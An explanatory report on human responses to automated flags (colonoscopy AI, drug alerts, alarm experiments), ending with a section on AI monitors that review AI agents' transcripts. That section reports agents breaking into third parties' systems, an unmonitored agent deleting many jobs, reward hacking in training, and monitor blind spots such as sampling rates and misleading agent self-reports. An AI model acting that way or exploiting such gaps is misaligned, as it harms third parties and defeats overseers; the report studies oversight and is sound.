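In two of the groups, the "no target" labels were right 90% of the time, so students in both had equally good reason to rely on them. But the "target" labels were right 95% of the time in one group and only 75% in the other, and only the group with the more accurate "target" labels relied significantly on the "no target" labels. In the two remaining groups, the "no target" labels were right 75% of the time in one and 95% in the other. Those groups did not differ significantly in how much they followed the "target" labels, although they were small.

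These students may have stopped trusting the all-clears at the first sign that the system was unreliable because they were more afraid of missing a target than of reporting one that wasn't there. Another possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. In most workplaces a false alarm is obvious once somebody checks it, while nobody may ever discover a miss. That explanation fits less well here, because the students saw a label on every aided trial and learned after each one whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were visible.

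This could help explain why the airport screeners found most of the unflagged bombs. Only 60% of their detector's flags were right, and Huegli and colleagues argue that nobody can become complacent with such a system. It also means that if an office halves its false alarms but the system misses as many problems as before, staff may start to search unflagged cases less thoroughly. That need not make the office worse off overall. The students in every group would have done better by simply following the labels, so they trusted the system too little.

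### Detection after a period with AI

Habits formed while using a system could persist when it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and then used it on some dates and not on others. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

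Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the software arrived and three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reasons for the examination, the odds of finding one were 31% lower after the software arrived. The doctors knew when the software was off, so they can't have mistaken the lack of a flag for an all-clear. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI left the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

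But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection, and doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Those times might have shown whether doctors were rushing.

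Two other results are reasons for caution. Detection fell most in the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen if their earlier few months were unusually good by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, more than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% before the software arrived. Either regular use of AI had weakened the doctors' search so much that AI could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection in all examinations. Budzyń and colleagues draw attention to the first possibility. If it is right, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors may overstate its benefits, because using AI on other days may have made the unaided doctors worse.

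The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), provides contrary evidence. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

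| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth. That is less than the 31% fall in Poland, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. These doctors had not found more growths with AI, so they may never have relied on it, in which case losing it would not have made them worse.

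Pedersen and colleagues suggest a difference that might reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI affects habits of attention rather than skill, the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. An office that switches its flags off on some days could then do worse work on those days than if it had never had the system. The trial did not test this directly, and it had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout.

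### Warnings and the order of presentation

Warning people that flags can be wrong may not be enough to make them find what the system misses. When Kunar and Watson told students that the marks on a mammogram could cause them to miss a cancer, the warning made no difference. A stronger warning, combined with an instruction to ignore the marks, reduced false alarms and also reduced misses on images where the mark was in the wrong place. But problems are rare in most real reviewing, and in a version closer to that, where only one image in ten contained a target, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

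Another approach is to let reviewers search first and show them the flags afterwards. According to Kunar, the Food and Drug Administration requires American radiologists to use these marks this way. Critics worry that people will search carelessly if they know they will see flags later. Du-Crow and colleagues found some evidence of this with an eye tracker. People covered less of the image in their first search when they expected to see marks later than when they did not.

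Kunar compared two times for showing the marks, using 20 students who had no medical training. In one session, the students saw the marks from the start, and in the other they answered first, then saw the marks and answered again. Each session had 1,000 mammograms, 100 of them with a cancer. The marks were in the right place for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. They also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images.

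| | Marks visible from the start | Marks shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed overall | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers missed when the mark was right | 6% | 11% |

Students missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the images before seeing the marks, with no significant difference in false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that were correctly marked. Kunar suggests that people who had already decided there was no cancer were readier to dismiss a mark that contradicted them. The benefit came from images with a mark in the wrong place. When a cancer had no mark at all, the order made no significant difference, so this is better evidence that searching first helps with misplaced marks than with missing ones.

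Which order is better also depends on how good the system is, and the case for delaying its marks weakens as it improves. If the overall figures are simple averages of the three kinds of cancer image, searching first leads to fewer misses only when the system correctly marks less than about 74% of cancers. If they are weighted by the number of images of each kind, the limit is about 85%. Both limits assume that reviewers behave like Kunar's students, and trained radiologists may not.

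The experiment's way of counting successes is also a problem, because the students had to say only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Their second answers took about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they probably did not search the image again. Kunar thinks they trusted that the software had noticed something they had missed. A student who changed their answer to "cancer" because of a mark on healthy tissue would get credit if there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. A radiologist who did the same might send the patient for tests of the wrong spot.

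Letting people choose whether to see the marks worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could ask for the marks after giving their first answer, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks were always visible, though their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. According to RSNA, Gommers and colleagues are now using an eye tracker to compare marks that appear immediately with marks shown on request.

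## What happens when there are too many alerts

Hospital prescribing software offers a good test of whether flags can have any influence when reviewers dismiss nearly all of them, because doctors get many alerts and the software records how they respond. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts badly with another drug. The doctor can then change the order or dismiss the warning. Researchers call a dismissal an override.

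O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

On average, clinicians still accept one alert in five, and a few of those decisions may matter a lot. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) describes an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. The analysis estimated that the alerts prevented 402 adverse drug events, or about one for every 700 prescriptions, and that 49 of these events were potentially serious. So a system can have some influence even if people dismiss most of its flags. The effect of the dismissed flags is harder to determine.

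### Why the override rate does not measure fatigue

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in proper responses to alerts after exposure to many of them. Doctors are right to dismiss many alerts, so a high override rate is not always a sign of fatigue, though people often treat it as one. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. Doctors overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers considered most of the doctors' responses correct.

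A perfect doctor in that department would have acted on the 28 appropriate alerts and overridden the other 354, an override rate of 92.7%. A doctor who overrode 354 alerts at random would have had the same rate but acted on only about two of the 28 appropriate ones.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were right. The table shows some results from Nanji and colleagues' study of American outpatients. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that the overrides the experts judged were typical.

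| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that experts considered right | Share of all alerts that doctors wrongly overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but their allergy overrides were nearly always right and their interaction overrides were usually wrong. An office that tried to reduce its highest override rates would spend as much effort on allergy alerts as on kidney alerts.

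In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts for a better measure of alert fatigue. Only one review gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three covered whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues also question whether fatigue explains the results for outpatients, because doctors who had stopped paying attention to alerts in general should have overridden every type at a similar rate. The doctors may instead have underestimated how serious drug interactions are, or those alerts may have been poorly designed. If so, making the severity clearer would help more than restricting the alerts to fewer situations, which could also remove warnings that patients need.

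One proposal is to measure fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet tested it. Its advantage is that it counts a correct override as a good response, but a single overall rate could still hide fatigue.

Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are true. At first the reviewer acts on 90 of the true alerts and dismisses 810 of the 900 false ones. A year later, the reviewer acts on only 50 of the true alerts but dismisses 850 of the false ones. In both months 900 of the 1,000 responses are right, but the number of true alerts dismissed has risen from 10 to 50. To detect this change, an office would need to track responses to true alerts separately, and so would have to find out which dismissed alerts were true.

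### Why people stop responding

Repetition may make people dismiss alerts more often. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of more than 611,000 drug allergy alerts at two American hospitals, where the override rate rose to about 88% over ten years. Doctors were more likely to override an alert they had seen before. Overriding a repeated alert can be sensible, since it adds no new evidence, and doctors often explained that the patient had already tolerated the drug. But they also overrode up to 74% of alerts about serious reactions with a strong clinical basis.

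False alarms, workload and repetition usually occur together in hospitals, so their effects are hard to separate there. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied some of these conditions in four laboratory experiments with 256 students.

The students ran a simulated chemical plant. A container of the product arrived about every ten seconds, and an alarm system indicated whether it was faulty. The students decided whether to send the container back for reworking while doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. The alarm always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones, but the proportion of faulty containers differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were true was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The students practised with the system and then received its true error rates. They earned two points for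 each correct decision and lost two for either kind of mistake.

| Experiment | Students | Checking an alarm | Other tasks | Response when only 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | One | By the second half, students acted on about 16% of alarms |
| 2 | 80 | Took about 8 seconds | One | Students checked nearly all alarms |
| 3 | 60 | Took about 14 seconds | One | Checking was still the most common response |
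| 4 | 60 | Possible, as in experiment 2 | Two | Students ignored most alarms |

In the first experiment, 35 students used a system whose alarms were true at most half the time. Sixteen of them ignored more than 90% of its alarms. This is the cry-wolf effect, but ignoring alarms was also a good way to earn points. If 30% of alarms are true and there is no way to tell which, a student who ignores them all will be right 70% of the time.

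Another 16 students acted on some alarms and ignored others. In probability matching, people respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true. When 30% of alarms are true, a student who acts on a random 30% of them will be right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Most of the 16 students acted on more alarms than matching would predict, perhaps because they were reluctant to ignore a warning.

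The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when the students could check an alarm. Even in the group where nine out of ten alarms were false, nobody ignored more than 90% of them. This group made the right decision after 98% of alarms. Students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time made the right decision after only 82% and 87% of alarms, respectively, because they often acted without checking.

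However, students who could check alarms completed fewer orders for chemicals. Among those whose alarms were true at most half of the time, the average was 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time a check took had little effect on how often students checked. Adding another task had a larger effect. When 10% of alarms were true, three of the twelve students now ignored more than 90% of them. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response.

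Reviewers of flagged cases can usually check a flag by opening the file, so the first experiment is a poor guide to their behaviour. The other experiments suggest that reviewers will keep checking even very inaccurate flags if they have enough time, but may give up if they have too much other work. But these students worked with the alarms for less than an hour, and every check gave them a definite answer. An official who spends months on files that often remain ambiguous may give up more readily.

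### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

In the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, one group of students heard 32 false alarms, while another group had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so the two kinds of error can be compared directly.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with 32 misses | Aid with 32 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a failure | 0.82 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 0.88 seconds | 1.91 seconds |
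| Ability to tell failures from normal readings, in standard deviations | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |

The students whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. The students whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group in speed or accuracy.

Despite the aid's false alarms, the students still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but they took longer to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms. In an office, a similar loss of trust could delay decisions rather than increase dismissals.

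False alarms may do more harm than misses partly because people notice them more easily. But *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) cites evidence that people use an aid with many false alarms less than one with many misses, even when both kinds of error are equally noticeable.

The experiment doesn't show that designers should accept more misses. It had only about eight students in each group, and they could still watch the gauge to find failures the system missed. In an office that never reviews unflagged cases, nobody would catch the misses. The experiment also compared equal numbers of false alarms and misses, while a lower threshold usually adds many false alarms for each miss it prevents.

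Wickens and Colcombe viewed false alarms more favourably. When they lowered the threshold of their cockpit alert, student pilots complied with it less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and controlled the simulated flight better. A slower response can be useful in this task because it becomes clearer over time whether two aircraft will come too close, whereas a doctor who waits before signing a prescription does not usually learn more about the patient. Wickens and Colcombe compared the thresholds across separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have affected the result.

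### How dismissed alerts affect outcomes

Reviewers spend time reading even the alerts they dismiss, and they spend much longer if they have to open a file first. The person whose case was flagged may also have to wait, for example when the model flags an advance that DWP staff later approve.

When there are too many alerts, reviewers may dismiss true alerts along with false ones. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. This link does not show how many events the alerts would have prevented, because doctors may override more alerts for very ill patients who have few other options. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes.

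Randomised trials can measure the whole effect of an alert on patients, including the effects of any distraction it causes. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often overlook. Software at six American hospitals randomly assigned 6,030 patients to have alerts or usual care.

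The alert popped up whenever a member of staff who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It linked to suggested tests but did not recommend a treatment for the particular patient. Staff could agree or disagree that the patient had a kidney injury, and either answer silenced the alert for that member of staff for 48 hours. The software generated 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient, including silent alerts recorded for patients in usual care. For half of the patients, at least seven members of staff triggered alerts by opening the record.

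The alerts changed treatment a little. For example, staff ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without. But the alerts did not reduce the main outcome, which was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without.

The results differed greatly between hospitals. (The percentages for teaching hospitals follow from the published totals.)

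| | Main outcome with alerts | Main outcome without alerts | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 20.9% | 21.6% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 8.6% |

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with alerts died, compared with 33 in a control group of almost the same size. The difference was statistically significant even after Wilson and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, which reduced the increase in risk from 82% to 58%. The death rate without alerts matched the rate at these hospitals in the two years before the trial, so the control group's rate was probably not low by chance.

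However, the worse results in the group with alerts may have been due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but decided to divide them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. The non-teaching hospitals had just 765 patients in total. Wilson and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for further research, and warn that something other than teaching status may explain the difference.

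Wilson and colleagues could not find out how the alerts might have caused the deaths. Extra fluids did not explain the result, nor did the number of other alerts that staff received, which the researchers used to test for alert fatigue. That test can't rule fatigue out, since two doctors who get the same number of alerts may respond very differently. The researchers also suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important care, or pressured them to do something unnecessary for fear of legal trouble. Teaching hospitals may have had better safeguards against such mistakes.

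Later evidence suggests that more specific alerts for the same condition can be more useful. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, describes a trial of more than 5,000 patients who had a kidney injury and were taking a drug that could make it worse. The alerts led doctors to stop more of these drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup of patients.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. It found no link between alerts and lower mortality, but patients with alerts were less likely to get worse. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised trials reported better outcomes for patients, while randomised trials have found less benefit and occasionally possible harm. When a study compares patients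 before and after a hospital introduces alerts, other improvements in care can make the alerts look more effective than they are.

### Choosing a threshold for busy reviewers

A lower threshold catches more problems only if reviewers continue to respond properly to the additional flags. For an office that reviews only flagged cases:

problems caught = number of problems × hit rate × share of true flags that reviewers act on

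In the example of 10,000 cases, the stricter threshold produces 155 flags, 56 of them true. The lower threshold produces 575 flags, 80 of them true. If reviewers act on 90% of the true flags at the stricter threshold, they catch about 50 of the 100 bad cases. To catch as many at the lower threshold, they must act on at least 63% of the true flags. If fatigue reduces the share below that, the lower threshold will catch fewer bad cases.

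Extra flags take up reviewers' time even if reviewers never tire of them. The lower threshold adds 420 flags, of which 24 are true. If each takes ten minutes to check, the office will need 70 more hours, or nearly three hours for each additional true flag. That may be worthwhile to find a fatal disease, but not to find a small overpayment.

Reviewers never see those 24 bad cases at the stricter threshold, so an office that moves its threshold should measure how many problems its reviewers catch in total. The override rate could fall simply because the remaining flags are more accurate.

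### Removing and grading alerts

An office can also remove the least useful alerts without changing the threshold for the rest. Poly and colleagues suggest removing warnings about allergies, duplicate drugs and preferred medicines first, because experts usually agree with doctors who override them. Many of the hospitals in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review restricted alerts to severe interactions or took the patient's laboratory results into account.

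It is less clear whether such changes reduce fatigue. Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override. The override rate falls from 90% to 80%, even if the doctors treat every remaining alert as before. Ray and colleagues point out that earlier research has not established whether attempts to reduce alerts prevented fatigue. To show that fatigue fell, a hospital would have to find that doctors respond better to the alerts it kept.

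Changing who sees an alert may also help. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) noted in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* that prescribers were more likely to accept alerts that matched their area of expertise, according to the summary by Pharmaceutical Press. This is an improvement only if the alerts are right.

Grading keeps the extra flags but separates strong warnings from weak ones. In the main example, the office could mark the 155 cases above the stricter threshold in red and the other 420 flagged cases in amber. About 36% of the red flags would be correct, but only 5.7% of the amber ones would be. A busy reviewer could then check the red cases first, instead of treating all 575 flags as equally likely to be right.

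Experiments on graded alerts have produced mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe describe an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alerts improved people's responses when their other task was difficult. In Wickens and Colcombe's own first experiment, pilots responded faster with graded alerts when the flying task was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. Overall, a system with three levels was no better than one with two.

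The middle level in their experiments may have been too uninformative to help. About half of the aircraft that triggered it were on a collision course, close to the share among all aircraft, so it gave pilots little reason to change their estimate. An amber flag in the example above would be more useful, because it raises the chance of a problem from 1% to 5.7%. Manzey and colleagues report that graded alarms have significantly improved decisions when people had no other information to check. Reviewers who can open the file may gain less in accuracy, but they could use the grades to decide which file to open first.

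## AI models that flag the actions of AI agents

AI companies now use flag-only systems to monitor their own AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and reading the results. Each session produces a transcript of the agent's actions and usually its written reasoning. A reviewer can check the transcript for anything the company would not have allowed.

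Nobody could read all the transcripts. If a company's agents complete 20 million sessions in five months and each takes five minutes to read, the company would need about 1,900 full-time reviewers. Some sessions would take far longer to read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated several in which the agent worked for 10 to 34 hours, including one in which it took more than 2,000 actions.

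Companies therefore have another model read the transcripts and pass a few of them to people. Researchers call this model a trusted monitor if its developers are confident that it won't work against them, even though they are less sure of the agent. Monitors often read a session only after it has ended. By then a reviewer can't prevent what the agent did, but can investigate, repair the damage and change the agent's instructions or access. A monitor that stops the agent by itself is not flag-only. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a monitor for high-risk tests, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

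### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI uses one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor the agents that write code for its staff, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor reads each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns it a category and a severity level. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams. No real session triggered the highest severity level.

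People received one in 20,000 sessions (0.005%) if there were 20 million, or one in 90,000 if there were 90 million. Either way, the teams had about seven alerts a day. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to make the agents misbehave, so fewer than 1,000 concerned ordinary work.

The count of zero cases at the highest severity level depends on the monitor's grading. If the monitor had graded a very serious case as moderate, a person would still have seen it, but if it had found nothing wrong, the case would have looked like any session with no problems.

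Even a few alerts can affect many sessions. OpenAI used what it found to change the agents' general instructions and some related safeguards, which apply to later sessions whether or not the monitor flags them.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups. But 0.1% of 20 million sessions is 20,000, or twenty times the number of alerts, and custom set-ups may also carry more risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's monitoring did not cover the employee's sessions. The agent started several others, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record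 to confirm this.

### Comparing the monitor with employee reports

OpenAI also compared its monitor's flags with reports from employees. The monitor had flagged every session that employees reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. This shows that it can catch the kinds of misbehaviour that people notice, but is much weaker evidence about how well it catches the kinds that nobody notices.

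Suppose that 200 sessions contain misbehaviour. In 20 of them the misbehaviour is conspicuous, perhaps because the agent deletes a colleague's files, and employees report all 20. The monitor flags those 20 and 50 of the 180 that employees did not report. It misses the other 130, so its hit rate is only 35%.

The cases that employees notice are probably also the easiest to spot in a transcript, so the comparison is less informative than it would be if employees noticed misbehaviour at random. If they did, 20 reports, all flagged by the monitor, would make it unlikely that the monitor missed more than about 14% of cases, and 300 such reports would lower that limit to about 1%.

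The comparison could also become less useful over time. Employees who know that a monitor reads every session may watch their agents less closely, just as some radiologists search less when software has marked nothing. They would then report fewer cases, which would make it easier for the monitor to match them all. This is an inference from studies of other alerts, and OpenAI's figures don't show whether it happens.

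OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. Its latest monitor performed perfectly in separate tests where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company notes that these tests are easier than real use in several respects. Random audits of unflagged transcripts would provide more direct evidence, though they would have to be very large to find such rare problems.

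### Why companies use more than one stage

When problems are very rare, a single monitor can easily send people too many false alarms. In the table below, 10 of 10 million sessions are bad. The first model flags 9 of them and 1% of the rest. The second model reads only those flagged sessions and keeps 8 of the 9 bad ones and 0.5% of the false alarms.

| | Bad sessions | Sound sessions | Share that are bad |
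|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the first model | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| Kept by the second model | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The second model reduces the reviewers' work from about 100,000 sessions to about 500. It can't recover the bad session that the first model missed, and it wrongly clears another that the first model flagged. Even after both stages, more than 98% of the flags are false. The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. Similar models may misread the same harmless command in the same way, and then the second stage would remove few of the false alarms.

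For a bad session to have any consequences, it has to get through every stage:

chance that a person acts on a bad session = share of sessions scanned × hit rate of the first model × hit rate of the second model × share of true flags that the person accepts

Each rate applies to the bad sessions that passed the previous stage. If all four rates are 90%, people will act on only 66% of bad sessions.

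Anthropic monitors its own agents this way. ai.rud.is reports that a second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. Over five months that would be nearly 1,100, close to OpenAI's total. Both companies may have set their systems to suit the number of cases their staff can handle, though the similarity could be a coincidence.

The share of traffic scanned varied greatly by type. One monitor scanned all the reasoning from agents in the most common set-ups, while another scanned 25% of consequential actions by coding agents, 0.2% of some other internal traffic and 0.02% of the rest. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Longer attacks are more likely to be sampled. If the sampling picks individual actions, a 0.2% rate gives about a one in four chance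 of including at least one from an attack of 150 actions. The monitor can also miss a problem in the traffic it scans. When Anthropic later ran its two-stage system on three incidents, it found that the system would have flagged two. In the third, the agent's own account of its situation misled the monitor.

### The incident that the first scan missed

In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model tries to break into a practice system so that its developers can learn how capable it is. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed environment during such a test, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own tests. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had ended.

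Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30.

The company had relied on an AI agent's search to disclose the first three incidents quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that the company had asked to investigate independently. The transcripts included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine in January.

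The company's scan did not include the fourth transcript, so even a perfect monitor with perfect reviewers would have missed it. The Office of Rep. Casar had already asked in a letter which periods, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were only three incidents.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 380 years of full-time work, so Claude did the second stage too. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

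The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in 69 million of the transcripts scanned. The scan found them all again, which is reassuring, but the company knew about all four when it designed the scan. Like the comparison with employee reports, this is a test on known cases. The search also concerned internet access, so its result is not evidence that the agents behaved well in other ways.

### A setting that turned off both flags and records

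The next case shows how a gap in scanning can mislead reviewers, although it concerns people's requests to AI models rather than agents' actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic has classifiers that should detect and block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on these platforms, where about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic.

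The company's records would look the same after eleven months with the classifiers off as after eleven months without a suspicious request. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. The company has since raised its rating for that period to low and said that the February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

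The raw transcripts still existed, so the company could search them later. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Flagged conversations | Number | Number that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From the company's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |

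Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they read, although a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The random sample came from conversations that the model had already flagged, so it can help check whether the red-teaming was genuine, but not whether Sonnet 5 missed anything. It is also small. If 3% of the 378 conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have included none of them about 40% of the time.

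The number of red-teaming conversations might have helped the company notice the fault earlier. People were deliberately asking for harmful content, so working classifiers would presumably have flagged some of it, and a long period without any flags should have been suspicious. The company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Correct flags that people dismissed

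Reviewers can also dismiss a monitor's correct flag. The best evidence of this comes from training. AI models learn by practising tasks in training environments, and a flawed environment may reward a model for cheating. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag suspicious environments, and a person then decides whether each one has a problem.

By spring 2026, flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

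This does not show that the reviewers were careless. If many of the flags were wrong, even careful reviewers would have dismissed some correct ones. Rarity is unlikely to explain the dismissals, because flawed environments were common. The workload may have contributed, as it did in the chemical plant experiments.

The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more accurate. Stricter criteria alone could also lead reviewers to accept more false flags. That would do less harm here than in a benefits office, where an honest person could be refused a claim, because it would usually lead to an unnecessary repair or delay to a training environment.

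### What carries over from studies of other alerts

Some of the earlier findings about alerts probably apply to people who review AI agents, but the company reports don't test this, so the points below are inferences.

People searching images missed more targets when targets were rare. Bad agent sessions are probably even rarer, but the relevant rate for reviewers is the share of bad sessions among those that reach them. In the two-stage example above, 1.6% of those sessions are bad, which is close to the lowest target rate in the image experiments, so reviewers might miss many of them too. However, reviewers have more time than someone glancing at an image, and the students in the simulated plant kept checking even very inaccurate alarms when they had time.

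Red-teaming makes misbehaviour more common among the alerts, which could keep reviewers attentive. But reviewers who know that many alerts come from colleagues' tests may treat a real case as another test. They could avoid this by investigating each alert fully before finding out whether it was a test.

Alert fatigue should matter less for a model in the second stage, since it does not get tired or bored. But models can judge the same evidence differently depending on what comes before it. During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly recognised only about 1% of the outputs it received from other systems as signs that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, they labelled 79% as coming from real systems. A second model that reads the first one's verdict before the transcript might be biased in a similar way. A company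 could test this by withholding the verdict from the second model in half the cases.

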